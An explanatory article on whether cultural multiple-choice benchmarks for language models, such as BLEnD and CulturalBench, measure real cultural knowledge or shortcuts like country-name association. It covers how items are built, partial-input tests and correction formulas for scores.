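# Do Cultural Benchmarks Measure Cultural Knowledge or Surface Patterns? The Evidence and the Controls

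## How cultural multiple-choice tests are built, and what a right answer could mean

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions meant to measure what a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, knows about the practices and norms of particular countries or groups. Most questions are about everyday life, such as what people eat on a holiday, which sport children play at school, or how people greet an elder. Language models learn from text, and the web has far more text about the United States than about Ethiopia or Assam. Researchers therefore expect models to know some places much better than others, and they use cultural benchmarks to measure the gap.

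Many cultural benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can easily grade a letter, whereas a free-text answer may be correct in wording that nobody anticipated. By 2024, scores already looked good. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists 85.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-4, as the best result on BLEnD, a widely used benchmark. A high score may come from knowledge of the country, but the model could also have matched the options to the country's name, eliminated whatever looked foreign, or seen the test during training. How easily a model can succeed in these other ways depends on how people construct the questions, which is easiest to see by following one question from start to finish.

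### From a template to an item

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that other teams have since translated and adapted. Its questions are built from templates with a blank for the country, so each template can be used for every country in the benchmark. *BLEnD-Vis*, an adaptation for models that also read images, includes this version of one template for West Java, a province of Indonesia: "What is a common snack for preschool kids in West Java?" The model chooses one of four options.

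| Option | Region whose annotators probably gave this answer |
|---|---|
| A. toast | Greece |
| B. candy | North Korea |
| C. mashed potato rice | Assam |
| D. jelly (marked correct) | West Java |

The right-hand column is an inference from *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which also has a reversed version of the question with regions as options, listed in this order. An item is a question together with its options and marked answer. Here, jelly is the answer key and the three wrong options are the distractors.

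First, at least two native annotators from each of 16 countries or regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. Myung and colleagues asked them to write questions with short, concrete answers and to avoid very stereotypical subjects. The researchers then removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, which left 500 question templates.

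Normally, five people from each place then answered each question, giving one to three short answers. If someone did not know, the team discarded that response and collected another, until it had five valid responses or more than five people had said they did not know. One or two reviewers per country then removed answers based on a misunderstanding, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English. The result is a count of how many people gave each answer. For street food in Mexico, tacos got five votes, quesadillas three and tamales two.

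The multiple-choice items, which exist only in English, come from the tallies. The answer with the most votes becomes the key. If several answers tie, each gets its own version of the item. British street food, for example, should have three versions, because kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips have two votes each. The distractors are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. Each needs at least two votes in its own country, and at most one can come from any one country. GPT-4 compared every candidate with all the answers from the target country, and the team excluded any candidate that meant the same as a local answer or was a kind of it (as an apple is a kind of fruit). If fewer than three candidates remained, GPT-4 generated dummy options to fill the gap.

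Before this stage, the team dropped a question if any country's annotators had marked it as not applicable to their culture, if more than three of them did not know the answer, or if every answer from a country had only one vote.

The team built an item from every possible set of three distractors, so a question with n distractors produces n(n−1)(n−2)/6 items. Five distractors give ten items, and six give twenty. This is how at most 500 templates became 37,557 multiple-choice items. The full set has 2,512 items about South Korea, but *CORAL* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before they answer, had 366 after keeping one randomly chosen version of each question. The repetition is also uneven. Of the 3,699 items about Iran, 2,135 are about holidays and leisure, so an average over all the Iranian items mostly reflects that topic. A model that consistently picks the right answer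 to a template with many distractors also gets credit for it many times.

### What BLEnD's rules leave open

The filter removes every other local answer from the options, and the remaining distractors come from abroad or from GPT-4. Jelly is therefore the only West Javanese option on the list. The whole multiple-choice part is designed this way, with the correct answer as the only option from the country in the question. A model could ignore the preschool children and the snack and answer the easier question of which of the four options belongs to West Java.

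The easier question is sometimes very easy to answer. One BLEnD item asks for the name of the most famous family in the UK and offers "father", "pashayevs", "the royal family" and "trump". The answer is obvious from "UK" and the four options alone. The snack item is much harder to answer this way. Nothing about jelly points to West Java, and a model that links Indonesia with rice might well choose the mashed potato rice from Assam. How often the shortcut works therefore has to be tested empirically, on more than a few items.

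The link between options and countries is strong enough for researchers to use. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) removes the country's name from BLEnD's questions but keeps the options, each of which stands for a country, so that choosing an option amounts to choosing a country.

The filter was reasonable because a second local answer among the options might also be correct, which would make the item unfair. To use local distractors safely, someone from West Java would have to confirm that each one is wrong, which takes time and money for every item. Borrowing answers from other countries takes less of both, and it supplies distractors that real people proposed for the same question. But a test-taker can then identify the correct answer from the country's name alone.

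The dummy options are probably even weaker. GPT-4 was instructed to write options that make sense as answers but could not be correct in any country. Meeting both requirements is hard, and a model can immediately rule out an option that meets only the second.

### CulturalBench and other ways of writing items

Chiu and colleagues built CulturalBench without templates. Each contributor thought of a situation from their own life, such as Singaporeans leaving a packet of tissues on a seat to reserve it. An AI helper turned the situation into a question with four options, which the contributor could edit. The contributor then tried the question on another AI model and could revise it to make it harder, for instance by phrasing it in the negative. This produced more than 3,600 questions, and the researchers kept just over 3,000.

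Five new annotators per region checked each question. They had to hold the right nationality and to have lived mainly in the region before the age of 18, and they could tick several options, say that none was correct, or admit that they did not know. A question stayed only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. That left 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. On 142 of them more than one option won a majority, and for these the options became combinations of statements. (There is also a harder true/false version of the whole set.)

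This is a stricter check than BLEnD's. As Chiu and colleagues point out, people supplied BLEnD's answers, but nobody reviewed the finished questions. But CulturalBench's distractors began as an AI assistant's suggestions, and some are weak. One item asks what Bengali men traditionally wear on Eid day, and the options are a kurta pajama, a suit and tie, a T-shirt and jeans, and a sports team's kit. A reader can rule out the kit without knowing anything about Bengal, and the kurta pajama is the only South Asian option. The country's name is a useful clue here as well. When Chiu and colleagues ignored the question and picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name, they got 40.4% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

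Some benchmarks, such as SeaExam for Southeast Asia, take their items from school and public examinations instead. Examiners usually write distractors from within the same syllabus, so the country's name should be less of a clue to the answer. But past papers circulate online with their answers, which makes memorization a serious alternative explanation for correct responses. A syllabus also covers what a ministry wants pupils to learn, rather than everyday practices such as what toddlers eat.

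Other benchmarks use a model to write the questions. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes CultureSynth-7, in which a model generates questions and answers in seven languages from retrieved factual texts. The best of 14 models scored above 75% on it when it was new. Chiu and colleagues worry that such tests carry over the biases of the models they are meant to measure. If one model decides which answer is typical of Greece and a related model takes the test, a right answer may show only that both models associate the same things with Greece.

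### What would count as knowing

A test needs a definition of "knowledge" that someone could check. A workable one is that the model's answer must depend jointly on the question, the country and the option. If only the country changes, the answer should change wherever people's habits differ. It should also change when the question changes but the country stays the same.

Suppose the options are always jelly, toast, cilok (chewy balls of tapioca) and pita gyro. BLEnD's annotators supplied all four answers, but the combination is invented. Two questions, each asked about the same two places, then have four different right answers.

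| | West Java | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Common snack for preschool children | jelly | toast |
| Popular street food | cilok | pita gyro |

A model that only links things with places gives one answer per column and gets at most two of the four right. A model that only considers what sort of food the question is about gives one answer per row and also gets at most two right. On BLEnD's own items, the first model could in principle get everything right, because no item offers both jelly and cilok as options.

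Even this small grid is not quite strict enough. Write a model's preference for an option o, given a question q and a country c, as a sum:

s(q, c, o) = a(o) + b(q, o) + d(c, o) + k(q, c, o)

Here a is the general appeal of the option, b is how well it fits the question in any country, d is how strongly it is associated with the country whatever the question, and k is the remaining fit between this option and this question in this particular country. The sum is a bookkeeping device, not a description of how a model computes its answer, but it shows that b and d together can fill in the whole grid. If jelly is associated with Indonesia as well as with snacks, a model can choose it in the top left cell without knowing any fact about the children of West Java.

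To isolate k, an item needs a distractor that fits both the question and the country but is still wrong. BLEnD's tallies contain material for some such items. When asked on which holiday the whole family gets together, American annotators gave Thanksgiving four votes and Christmas two, while UK annotators gave Christmas five. Christmas is also a family holiday in the United States, so a model that ranked Thanksgiving first for the United States and Christmas first for the UK would show something close to the knowledge in question. But BLEnD's filter would keep Christmas out of the American item because some Americans had named it.

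A shortcut, then, is any way of choosing the right option that does not need the knowledge the item is meant to test. For the snack item there are five routes to "jelly", of which the first is the intended one:

1. Knowledge. The model has learned that small children in West Java commonly eat jelly, and the question brings that fact into play.
2. Country association. The model picks whatever is most strongly linked to the name "West Java", regardless of the question. Myung and colleagues met a plain case of this in GPT-4's free answers: it often replied to food questions about West Java with "seblak", a famous dish from the region.
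3. Cues within the option set. The right option may be longer, more specific or worded differently from the rest, or it may be the odd one out. A model can use such cues with both the question and the country hidden. (BLEnD puts its options in alphabetical order, so it does not favour one position on purpose.)
4. Elimination. The model rejects toast as Western and mashed potato rice as a meal, and is left with two sweets. It may know a lot about Greece and nothing about West Java.
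5. Remembered items. Myung and colleagues published the questions and answers online, where companies gather training data. The presence of test items or their answers in that data is called contamination.

A blind guess is also right one time in four. A model can combine these routes, for example by eliminating two options and then using an association to choose between the others. We can't tell from a single right answer whether it did this.

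Whether country association counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to support. A model that links cilok with West Java has learned something true, and that is enough for some purposes, such as tagging recipes by region. But someone who reads "85% on everyday knowledge" will expect the model to give a visiting nursery teacher sensible advice, which takes more than associating a dish with a province. A model with only that association could suggest serving seblak, a spicy West Javanese dish, to three-year-olds.

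### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a score reflects the ability it is named after. Validity is lower when something other than that ability raises or lowers the score, as the shortcuts do. It is also lower when the test covers only a small part of the ability, as a "culture" test would if it were limited to holidays and snacks.

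A common way to check a test is to see whether its results agree with those of a different test of the same ability. BLEnD also has short-answer questions without options, and Myung and colleagues compared average scores on the two formats across the 16 countries and regions. Multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.98 with short-answer scores in English, and at 0.93 when short answers in local languages were included. This is evidence that the two formats rank countries similarly, but it is weaker evidence of how models arrive at their answers. A country with a lot of text on the web will have both better-known facts and stronger associations, so the same ranking would appear if the multiple-choice scores came largely from association.

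Whether a question names the country also matters. Branco and colleagues object that users do not begin their questions with "in Portugal", and they call the country's name in BLEnD's questions a crutch. They wrote 327 questions in Portuguese about Portuguese culture that avoid naming the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered 35.8% of them correctly, and 77.7% when instructed to assume the context of Portuguese culture. On 232 questions adapted from BLEnD, the same instruction made almost no difference (55.2% without it, 54.7% with it).

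Branco and colleagues conclude that naming the culture inflates scores, but the figures fit another explanation at least as well. Gemini evidently had many of the facts but did not treat a question in Portuguese as coming from someone in Portugal. Knowing what people do in a country and guessing which country a user has in mind are separate abilities, and a benchmark can validly test the first without testing the second.

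### How far to trust the answer key

The answer key, treated so far as the truth, is a summary of what a few people said. Across BLEnD's questions, the most popular answer got an average of 3.16 votes out of five, even though each annotator could give up to three answers. The average ranges from 2.78 in Northern Nigeria to 3.50 in South Korea, and for food questions in North Korea it is 2.61. These figures include the questions with the most scattered answers, which never became multiple-choice items. Agreement on the remaining items should therefore be somewhat higher, though a key can still rest on two votes.

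A small group of annotators can also be unrepresentative. For eight of the 16 places, Myung and colleagues could not find enough people through a crowdsourcing site, so they recruited five annotators directly for each. The five from West Java were all under 30, the five from Ethiopia were all men, the five from Assam were all women, and three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that such small groups may not represent a country.

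Candy could become a distractor in the snack item because no local annotator had given it, or anything GPT-4 classified as equivalent, as an answer. Children in West Java presumably do eat candy, but a mother from Bandung who picks it is marked wrong.

The opposite error, an answer key that is itself a cliché, is harder to see. Branco and colleagues argue that asking what people in a country "usually" do requires loose generalisations, which differ from person to person and tend towards what a tourist would notice. BLEnD's instructions discouraged question writers from choosing stereotyped topics but gave no such warning to the people answering. Someone who must name one street food for a whole country will tend to name the famous one, and a majority vote then favours it again.

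CulturalBench's stricter threshold may have a similar effect. It removed more than two in five of the questions that reached the annotators, and the questions on which four out of five annotators agree are likely to include the best-known customs. Allowing several correct answers helps with cases like eating utensils in China, where chopsticks come to mind first but people also use spoons.

When the answer marked correct is a stereotype, a model can choose it just by associating the thing with the country. A model that has learned only stereotypes will get the question right, while someone who knows how people there actually live may get it wrong.

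### Six design choices that flatten culture

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 cultural benchmarks from the side of anthropology, a discipline that treats culture as something people do, dispute and change. They found six recurring design choices that oversimplify it, and marked which benchmark makes which. (Their table has 21 rows, although the text speaks of 20 benchmarks.)

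| Design choice | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 | BLEnD | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that favour Western, urban, online people | 20 | yes | yes |
| Countries as stand-ins for cultures | 6 | yes | no |
| A few annotators as stand-ins for a whole group | 16 | yes | yes |
| Moral judgement reduced to survey scales | 7 | no | no |
| Consensus assumed where people disagree | 6 | no | no |
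| Situations stripped of their context | 4 | no | no |

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that they are representative, so the counts describe this collection, not the whole field. Some of their marks also seem too lenient. CulturalBench sorts its questions by country or region much as BLEnD does. Both benchmarks also assume consensus, since BLEnD's multiple-choice part treats the most popular answer as correct and CulturalBench deletes questions on which people disagree. AlKhamissi and colleagues object to this practice in other benchmarks, arguing that disagreement is part of cultural life and a benchmark should record it.

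BLEnD's published data allow finer scoring than its multiple-choice format does. The files keep every answer with its vote count. When South Koreans were asked about common school cafeteria food, for example, kimchi got four votes and rice got three. A researcher could use these counts to give partial credit for rice, whereas the multiple-choice item can't include rice as either the right answer or a wrong one.

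## Tests with part of the item removed

The most direct way to look for a shortcut is a partial-input test, in which the researcher withholds something a knowledgeable answerer would need (the question, the country or the options). For example, one item asks about preschool snacks in West Java and offers toast, candy, mashed potato rice and jelly. Someone who sees the options without the question has to guess, and should be right about one time in four. If a model does much better than that over many items with the question removed, the remaining text contains a clue.

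### Where the test comes from

Researchers used this kind of test before chatbots, in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Around 2018, several teams trained models on the second sentence alone, which should have made the task impossible. On SNLI, a large English dataset, one such model scored 35 percentage points higher than always giving the most common label would. The crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences had left patterns that hinted at the label, such as words they often used for contradictions.

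Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, extended the test to multiple-choice questions and to language models that had not been trained on the trimmed items. They gave four models only the answer options from three general benchmarks, plus a few solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. Meta's LLaMA-2 had the best result, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, which was 33 points above that baseline.

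Balepur and colleagues then investigated why models could beat chance without seeing the question. To test for memorization, they kept the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. None did much better than the baseline. They also asked the models to guess the missing question from the options and then answer their own guess. In a sample from LLaMA-2, 43 cases led to the right option and had an invented question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. A model can therefore beat chance without the question through fairly sophisticated reasoning, as well as through simple cues such as one option being longer.

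HellaSwag was also the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were right. BLEnD has the same mixture in questions where GPT-4 wrote dummy options to fill a gap.

### What each missing part can reveal

A researcher can withhold three parts of a cultural item, and each combination of withheld parts tests for something different. The letters in the table stand for the terms of the earlier sum: general appeal (a), fit with the question (b), association with the country (d) and specific knowledge (k).

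| What the model sees | Terms it can use | What a score above chance would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | a | Right options differ visibly from wrong ones |
| Question and options | a, b | One option fits the question everywhere, or the model assumes the right country |
| Country and options | a, d | Country association works |
| Everything | a, b, d, k | Any of the above, or knowledge |

Finding no shortcut in one row doesn't rule out shortcuts in the others. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a modified version of SNLI. They added a code letter to each sentence, so that A with B meant "implies" and A with F meant "contradicts". Neither letter reveals the answer alone, so the code only helps a model that sees both sentences, which can then get every answer right without understanding either one. They found a milder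 case in the original dataset. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a human reader, raised the score to 74.6%.

BLEnD's items resemble the code letters. Most distractors are correct answers for some other country, so the same four options could appear in a Greek item with toast as the correct answer. An options-only run could then score near 25% and make the benchmark look free of shortcuts, even if the country's name and the options together were enough to find most answers. The most important run for BLEnD therefore hides the question but shows the country and the options. Even that run would not detect a model that adds b and d, because adding them requires the whole item.

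### The country-name test on CulturalBench

Chiu and colleagues ran a similar test on CulturalBench without a chatbot. They wanted to explain why o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice items, close to the human annotators' 92.4%, but far lower when it had to judge each option separately.

They used an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For each item, they computed embeddings of the country's name and each of the four options. They then picked the option whose embedding was most similar to the name's, as measured by cosine similarity, a standard way to compare embeddings. This procedure got 40.4% of the items right, about 15 points more than guessing.

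The average similarity to the country's name was 0.166 for correct options and 0.145 for options in general. The difference is small but statistically significant, and using it to choose answers gives about 260 more right answers over 1,696 items than guessing would.

The 40.4% figure probably underestimates what country association can achieve. The embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, is a cheap general-purpose tool, and a large chatbot has presumably learned far richer links between countries and things. But some of the 15 points may have nothing to do with the particular country. If correct options tend to be more specific or sound more "cultural", they could lie closer to any country's name. A simple control would repeat the procedure with the wrong country's name, for instance by comparing the options of a Bangladeshi item with "Peru". Any advantage that remained would come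 from the options themselves.

### Correcting a score for the shortcut

How much of o1's 89.6% could this shortcut explain? Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share K of the items and uses the shortcut on all the rest, where it succeeds with probability s. Its accuracy a (here a score, no longer the appeal of an option) is then

a = K + (1 − K)s, which rearranges to K = (a − s)/(1 − s).

With s = 0.25, this is the usual correction for guessing, and it gives o1 about 86%, compared with about 83% when s = 0.404. Correcting for the country-name shortcut instead of blind guessing therefore lowers the estimate by only three or four points.

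The formula assumes independence, meaning that the shortcut works as often on items the model does not know as on those it does. This is doubtful, because famous dishes are both easier to know and more strongly linked to their country. The shortcut may well fail more often on obscure items, which the model is less likely to know, and in that case 83% is too low. If the shortcut instead works more often on items the model does not know, 83% is too high.

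Choosing the option closest to the country's name fails on 59.6% of the items. Even if o1 got all of the other 40.4% right, the remaining 49.2 points of its 89.6% score must come from items where this shortcut fails. o1 therefore answered at least 83% of those items correctly (49.2 divided by 59.6), while a model that only followed the shortcut would get none of them right. The shortcut exists, but it can't be the main explanation of o1's score, and this conclusion doesn't depend on independence.

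This rules out one crude version of country association, and a better version would leave more doubt about how much the models know. A shortcut would have to score 79% on its own for the formula to put o1's knowledge at only half of the items. The correction matters more for weaker models. A score of 60% on CulturalBench falls to 47% after the correction for guessing and to 33% after the correction for the country-name shortcut.

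### Answers without questions in a Ghanaian and American test

Testing a chatbot with the question removed is more informative than testing an embedding model the same way. In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) ran this test on AMAMMERe, a set of items about everyday life in Ghana and the United States.

Acquaye and her coauthors started with 200 questions from existing common-sense benchmarks. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, chose questions where she expected Ghanaians to disagree with the marked answer. Participants suggested 25 more. Volunteers from Ghana and the United States wrote right and wrong answers, and others rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale. Each question then got four options, one rated good and one rated bad by Ghanaians, and one rated good and one rated bad by Americans. For a question about where to keep coins, the good answers were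 a susu box (a Ghanaian savings box) and a piggy bank, and the bad ones were an asanka (a clay grinding bowl) and a wishing well. After both groups checked the questions a final time, 175 remained, each with one version set in Ghana, one set in the United States and one that named no country.

In the answer-only run, the models saw only the four options. Two of the four are right for someone, so random guessing picks one of those two half the time.

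| Model | Options only: Ghanaian answer | Options only: American answer | Options only: either | Question without country: Ghanaian answer | Question without country: American answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.9% | 24.9% | 54.8% | 36.8% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.9% | 33.3% | 68.2% | 28.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.1% | 36.0% | 74.1% | 30.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.8% | 41.6% | 83.4% | 23.4% | 68.6% |

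When shown only the answers, most models chose Ghanaian and American ones about equally often. Acquaye and colleagues took this as reassuring evidence that the wording of the Ghanaian answers did not cause the models' later preference for American answers. That is a fair conclusion about bias between the two countries.

But in the "either" column, Llama 3 70B avoided both bad answers 83% of the time without seeing the question. The researchers had edited the answers into a common style, so differences in length or grammar probably don't explain this. More likely, the model inferred the question from the options. A susu box and a piggy bank are both used for saving money, for example, while a grinding bowl is not. Balepur and colleagues observed the same kind of question-guessing. Rejecting the bad answers, which is half the work in an AMAMMERe item, therefore takes little knowledge of either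 country.

The other half, choosing between the two good answers, depends on the country, and the models' choices did change with it. Llama 3 70B chose the Ghanaian answer for 60% of the versions set in Ghana and 18% of those set in the United States. It chose the American answer for 77% of the American versions. Country association could produce much of this pattern, though, since a model that links susu boxes with Ghana can pick the Ghanaian answer with little other knowledge.

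These figures also show that a corrected score depends heavily on which part of the item the researcher hides. If s is the options-only rate, Llama 3 70B's corrected score is 31% for Ghana and 61% for the United States. If s is the rate for the question without a country, the scores are 48% for Ghana and 27% for the United States, reversing the order. The first calculation measures what the whole question adds to the options, while the second measures what the country adds to the rest of the item. Specifying the United States adds little because the model was already assuming it. Neither Ghana score measures how much the model knows about Ghana, and a benchmark that reported only one of them would mislead readers.

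### Removing the country from NormAd

A researcher can also remove only the country. NormAd is a benchmark of short stories about manners in 75 countries, and the model judges whether the behaviour in each is acceptable. In one story, Sarah greets everyone individually at a friend's gathering before she sits down. The country is Egypt, and the expected answer is yes.

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, tested two models on stories with and without the country. They dropped stories labelled "neutral", so random guessing would score 50%.

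| Model | Without country | With country | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.2% | 70.5% | +7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 53.7% | −5.5 |

Llama achieved more than half of its advantage over a coin flip without being given the country's name. General good manners are enough for many stories, since greeting everyone, for example, is polite in most places. The country's name helps with some of the rest.

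The drop for GPT-5 is harder to explain. Borah and colleagues suggest that heavily tuned models default to Western norms and respond less to a country's name. That would explain a score that stays the same when the name appears, but not one that falls. GPT-5's answers evidently did change with the name, more often for the worse than for the better. The name may have led it to apply an unusual rule to stories where ordinary politeness gave the right answer, but this is a guess without the individual responses.

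The comparison itself is also questionable. GPT-5 was a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2025, so it would be odd for it to do little better than a coin flip at judging manners while a small Llama model from the year before reached 70%. In the same experiments, that Llama model scored 64.7% on CulturalBench's true/false version, but Chiu and colleagues measured 36.0% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so the two teams probably scored the test differently. The NormAd result shows that naming the country can lower a score, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5's knowledge of manners.

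### The missing runs on BLEnD

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published results for BLEnD with only the options shown, or with only the country and the options. This is surprising because BLEnD's design makes country association more useful for picking the right answer than CulturalBench's does, and the test would take little work.

The closest published work, *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, hides the country instead. Without a country, no option is wrong, so there is no accuracy to compare with 25%. When prompted to act as a person from a particular country, three open models (of 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters) chose that country's answer 42%, 50% and 58% of the time. These figures can't separate association from knowledge either, because the models saw the question, options and country together.

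*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar step, in which GPT-4o deleted every mention of a country from several sets of questions, including some from CulturalBench. One of the resulting items asks which style of festival best expresses "the collective cultural identity", a potluck of dishes from many backgrounds or a single national holiday. Nobody could answer this without knowing where the speaker lives. The model's choice shows which country it assumes by default, but doesn't test whether the original item had a shortcut.

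Newer benchmarks have kept the design that makes the missing run important. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared competition on everyday knowledge, uses four options that each represent a different country or region. Its annotators checked that only the marked answer was correct, which addresses a problem in BLEnD, where correct local answers can be marked wrong. This check does not stop a model from picking whichever option belongs to the country in the question.

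### Is the association itself cultural knowledge?

A serious objection to these tests is that a shortcut can itself be cultural knowledge. Chiu and colleagues illustrate the country-name shortcut with the link between chopsticks and China, which a model with no exposure to Chinese life would not have.

As with cilok and West Java, the model has learned something true, but knowing that a thing belongs to a country is different from knowing what role it has there. Someone who knows only that chopsticks belong to China will answer "chopsticks" when asked what people there use at the table, and also when asked what they use for soup, where a spoon is the better answer.

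The asanka shows the difference more clearly because it is as Ghanaian as the susu box. A model that relies only on an object's association with Ghana has no reason to choose one over the other as a place for coins. Acquaye and colleagues ran their Ghanaian questions with only the two Ghanaian options, so the country's name could not help, and Llama 3 70B chose the right one 87.7% of the time (chance is 50%). This is evidence that the model used more than association with the country. But the volunteers had rated the wrong answers as very implausible, so a model could often reject them using knowledge of what the objects are for, without knowledge of how Ghanaians live.

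A score corrected only for guessing is therefore appropriate for claiming that a model connects the right things with the right countries, but claiming that it knows everyday practice requires the stricter correction. The choice of correction hardly matters for o1 on CulturalBench. It could matter a great deal on BLEnD, but nobody can calculate the difference until someone measures s.

### A shortcut that is available but unused

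Even a high partial-input score would not prove that a model takes the shortcut when it sees the whole item. A model shown only the answer options has to rely on patterns in them, but it may ignore those patterns when the question is there. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested a similar possibility in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took inference items likely to contain a giveaway in the second sentence and rewrote the context so that the right label changed. In one item, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. A model trained on the flawed data and shown the full item gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change. For the eighth, it did so in only 42% of cases, so the giveaways still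 had some influence.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, did something similar for multiple choice. They built 820 questions from six common-sense benchmarks and paired them so that both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers. A model that ignores the question can score no better than 50%. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original benchmarks (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 is identical), so none of their original ranks depended mainly on reading the options alone. The stable ranking is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because it would also appear if all twelve models relied on the options to a similar degree.

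Balepur and Rudinger also warn against subtracting the options-only score from the full score and calling the remainder knowledge, because a model that can answer an item without the question may still use the question when it has it. The correction formula has the same weakness, since it describes what a model could gain by relying on a shortcut, whether or not it does. A low partial-input score is ambiguous too. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model may behave differently on a trimmed item because the item looks unlike its usual input.

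Researchers can test whether a model follows the country's name in CulturalBench using only the answers it has already given. The test uses items where the option most closely associated with the country's name is wrong. If the name has no influence, about a third of the model's mistakes on these items should fall on that option, because it is one of three wrong options. A much higher share would mean that the association, or something that goes with it, was leading the model to the wrong answer. With 89.6% accuracy, o1 made about 176 mistakes in all, which should be enough to detect a strong effect.

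## Changing the options and the answer format

Trimmed items look unlike ordinary questions, so researchers also look for shortcuts by keeping the question and changing the options or the answer format. Such a controlled change, called a perturbation, should leave the score of someone who knows the answer unchanged or change it by a predictable amount. When Chiu and colleagues changed CulturalBench's answer format, the best model's score fell by 28 points. The first step in interpreting this drop is to work out how much of it was predictable.

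### CulturalBench's two versions

The Easy version of CulturalBench is an ordinary multiple-choice test. For the Hard version, Chiu and colleagues split each item into four true-or-false questions, each pairing the original question with one option. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers all four correctly. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on the Easy version and 6.25% (0.5⁴) on the Hard version.

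These are some of the scores, all for models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.6% | 61.4% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 60.5% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 57.3% | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.3% | 38.9% | 45 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66.9% | 47.3% | 20 |
| Aya 8B | 64.8% | 28.7% | 36 |

Chiu and colleagues describe no test in which people judged the options one at a time, yet they give the human score as 92.4% on both versions, which makes the models' fall look damning. Their annotators saw all four options together and ticked every one that applied, a task somewhere between the two versions. Chiu and colleagues don't explain how they turned the ticks into a score.

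Whatever the method, the four-out-of-five rule for keeping questions guaranteed that the annotators' average agreement with the answer key would be at least 80%. If 92.4% is that average, all five agreed on about 62% of the items and four agreed on the rest. People judging "spoon" on its own might well do worse, and nobody knows by how much.

### What stricter scoring does by itself

Chiu and colleagues suspect that models do well on the Easy version partly by guessing the most likely option, such as the one closest to the country's name. They argue that the Hard version measures cultural knowledge more accurately because judging each option separately makes such guessing much harder.

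However, guessing isn't needed to explain a drop this large. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability p⁴. For p = 0.885 this is 61%, which is o1's Hard score. Scoring o1's multiple-choice Easy items in random groups of four, with credit only when all four are right, would similarly lower its score from 89.6% to about 64% (0.896⁴), without any change to the questions.

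Errors are probably not quite independent. o1 failed 38.6% of the Hard items, so its accuracy on individual statements was between 61.4%, if it misjudged all four statements in every failed item, and 90.4%, if it misjudged only one in each.

There is also a difference between choosing the best of four options and deciding whether a single one is good enough. A standard model from the psychology of perception covers both tasks. Suppose that a language model gives each option a number for how well it fits. For wrong options the number varies around 0, and for the right option around d, in both cases following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On the Easy version the model picks the option with the highest number. On the Hard version it answers "true" whenever the number is above a threshold t. Then

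Easy accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)³ dx

Hard accuracy = Φ(d − t) Φ(t)³

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The Easy formula averages, over every number x that the right option might get, the chance that all three wrong options get a lower one. The Hard formula multiplies the chance that the right option is above the threshold by the chance that all three wrong ones are below it.

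To match o1's Easy score, d has to be about 2.4. With the best possible threshold, about 1.6, the same model scores 67% on the Hard version. If the threshold is 0.4 too high or too low, its score falls to about 62%. So the same information about the options can produce both of o1's scores.

o1 could still have got these numbers through country association, by answering "true" whenever an option sounds right for the country. The country-name method gets 40.4% on the Easy version. By the same formulas, a shortcut with that score could reach about 19% on the Hard version, which is still three times the chance rate.

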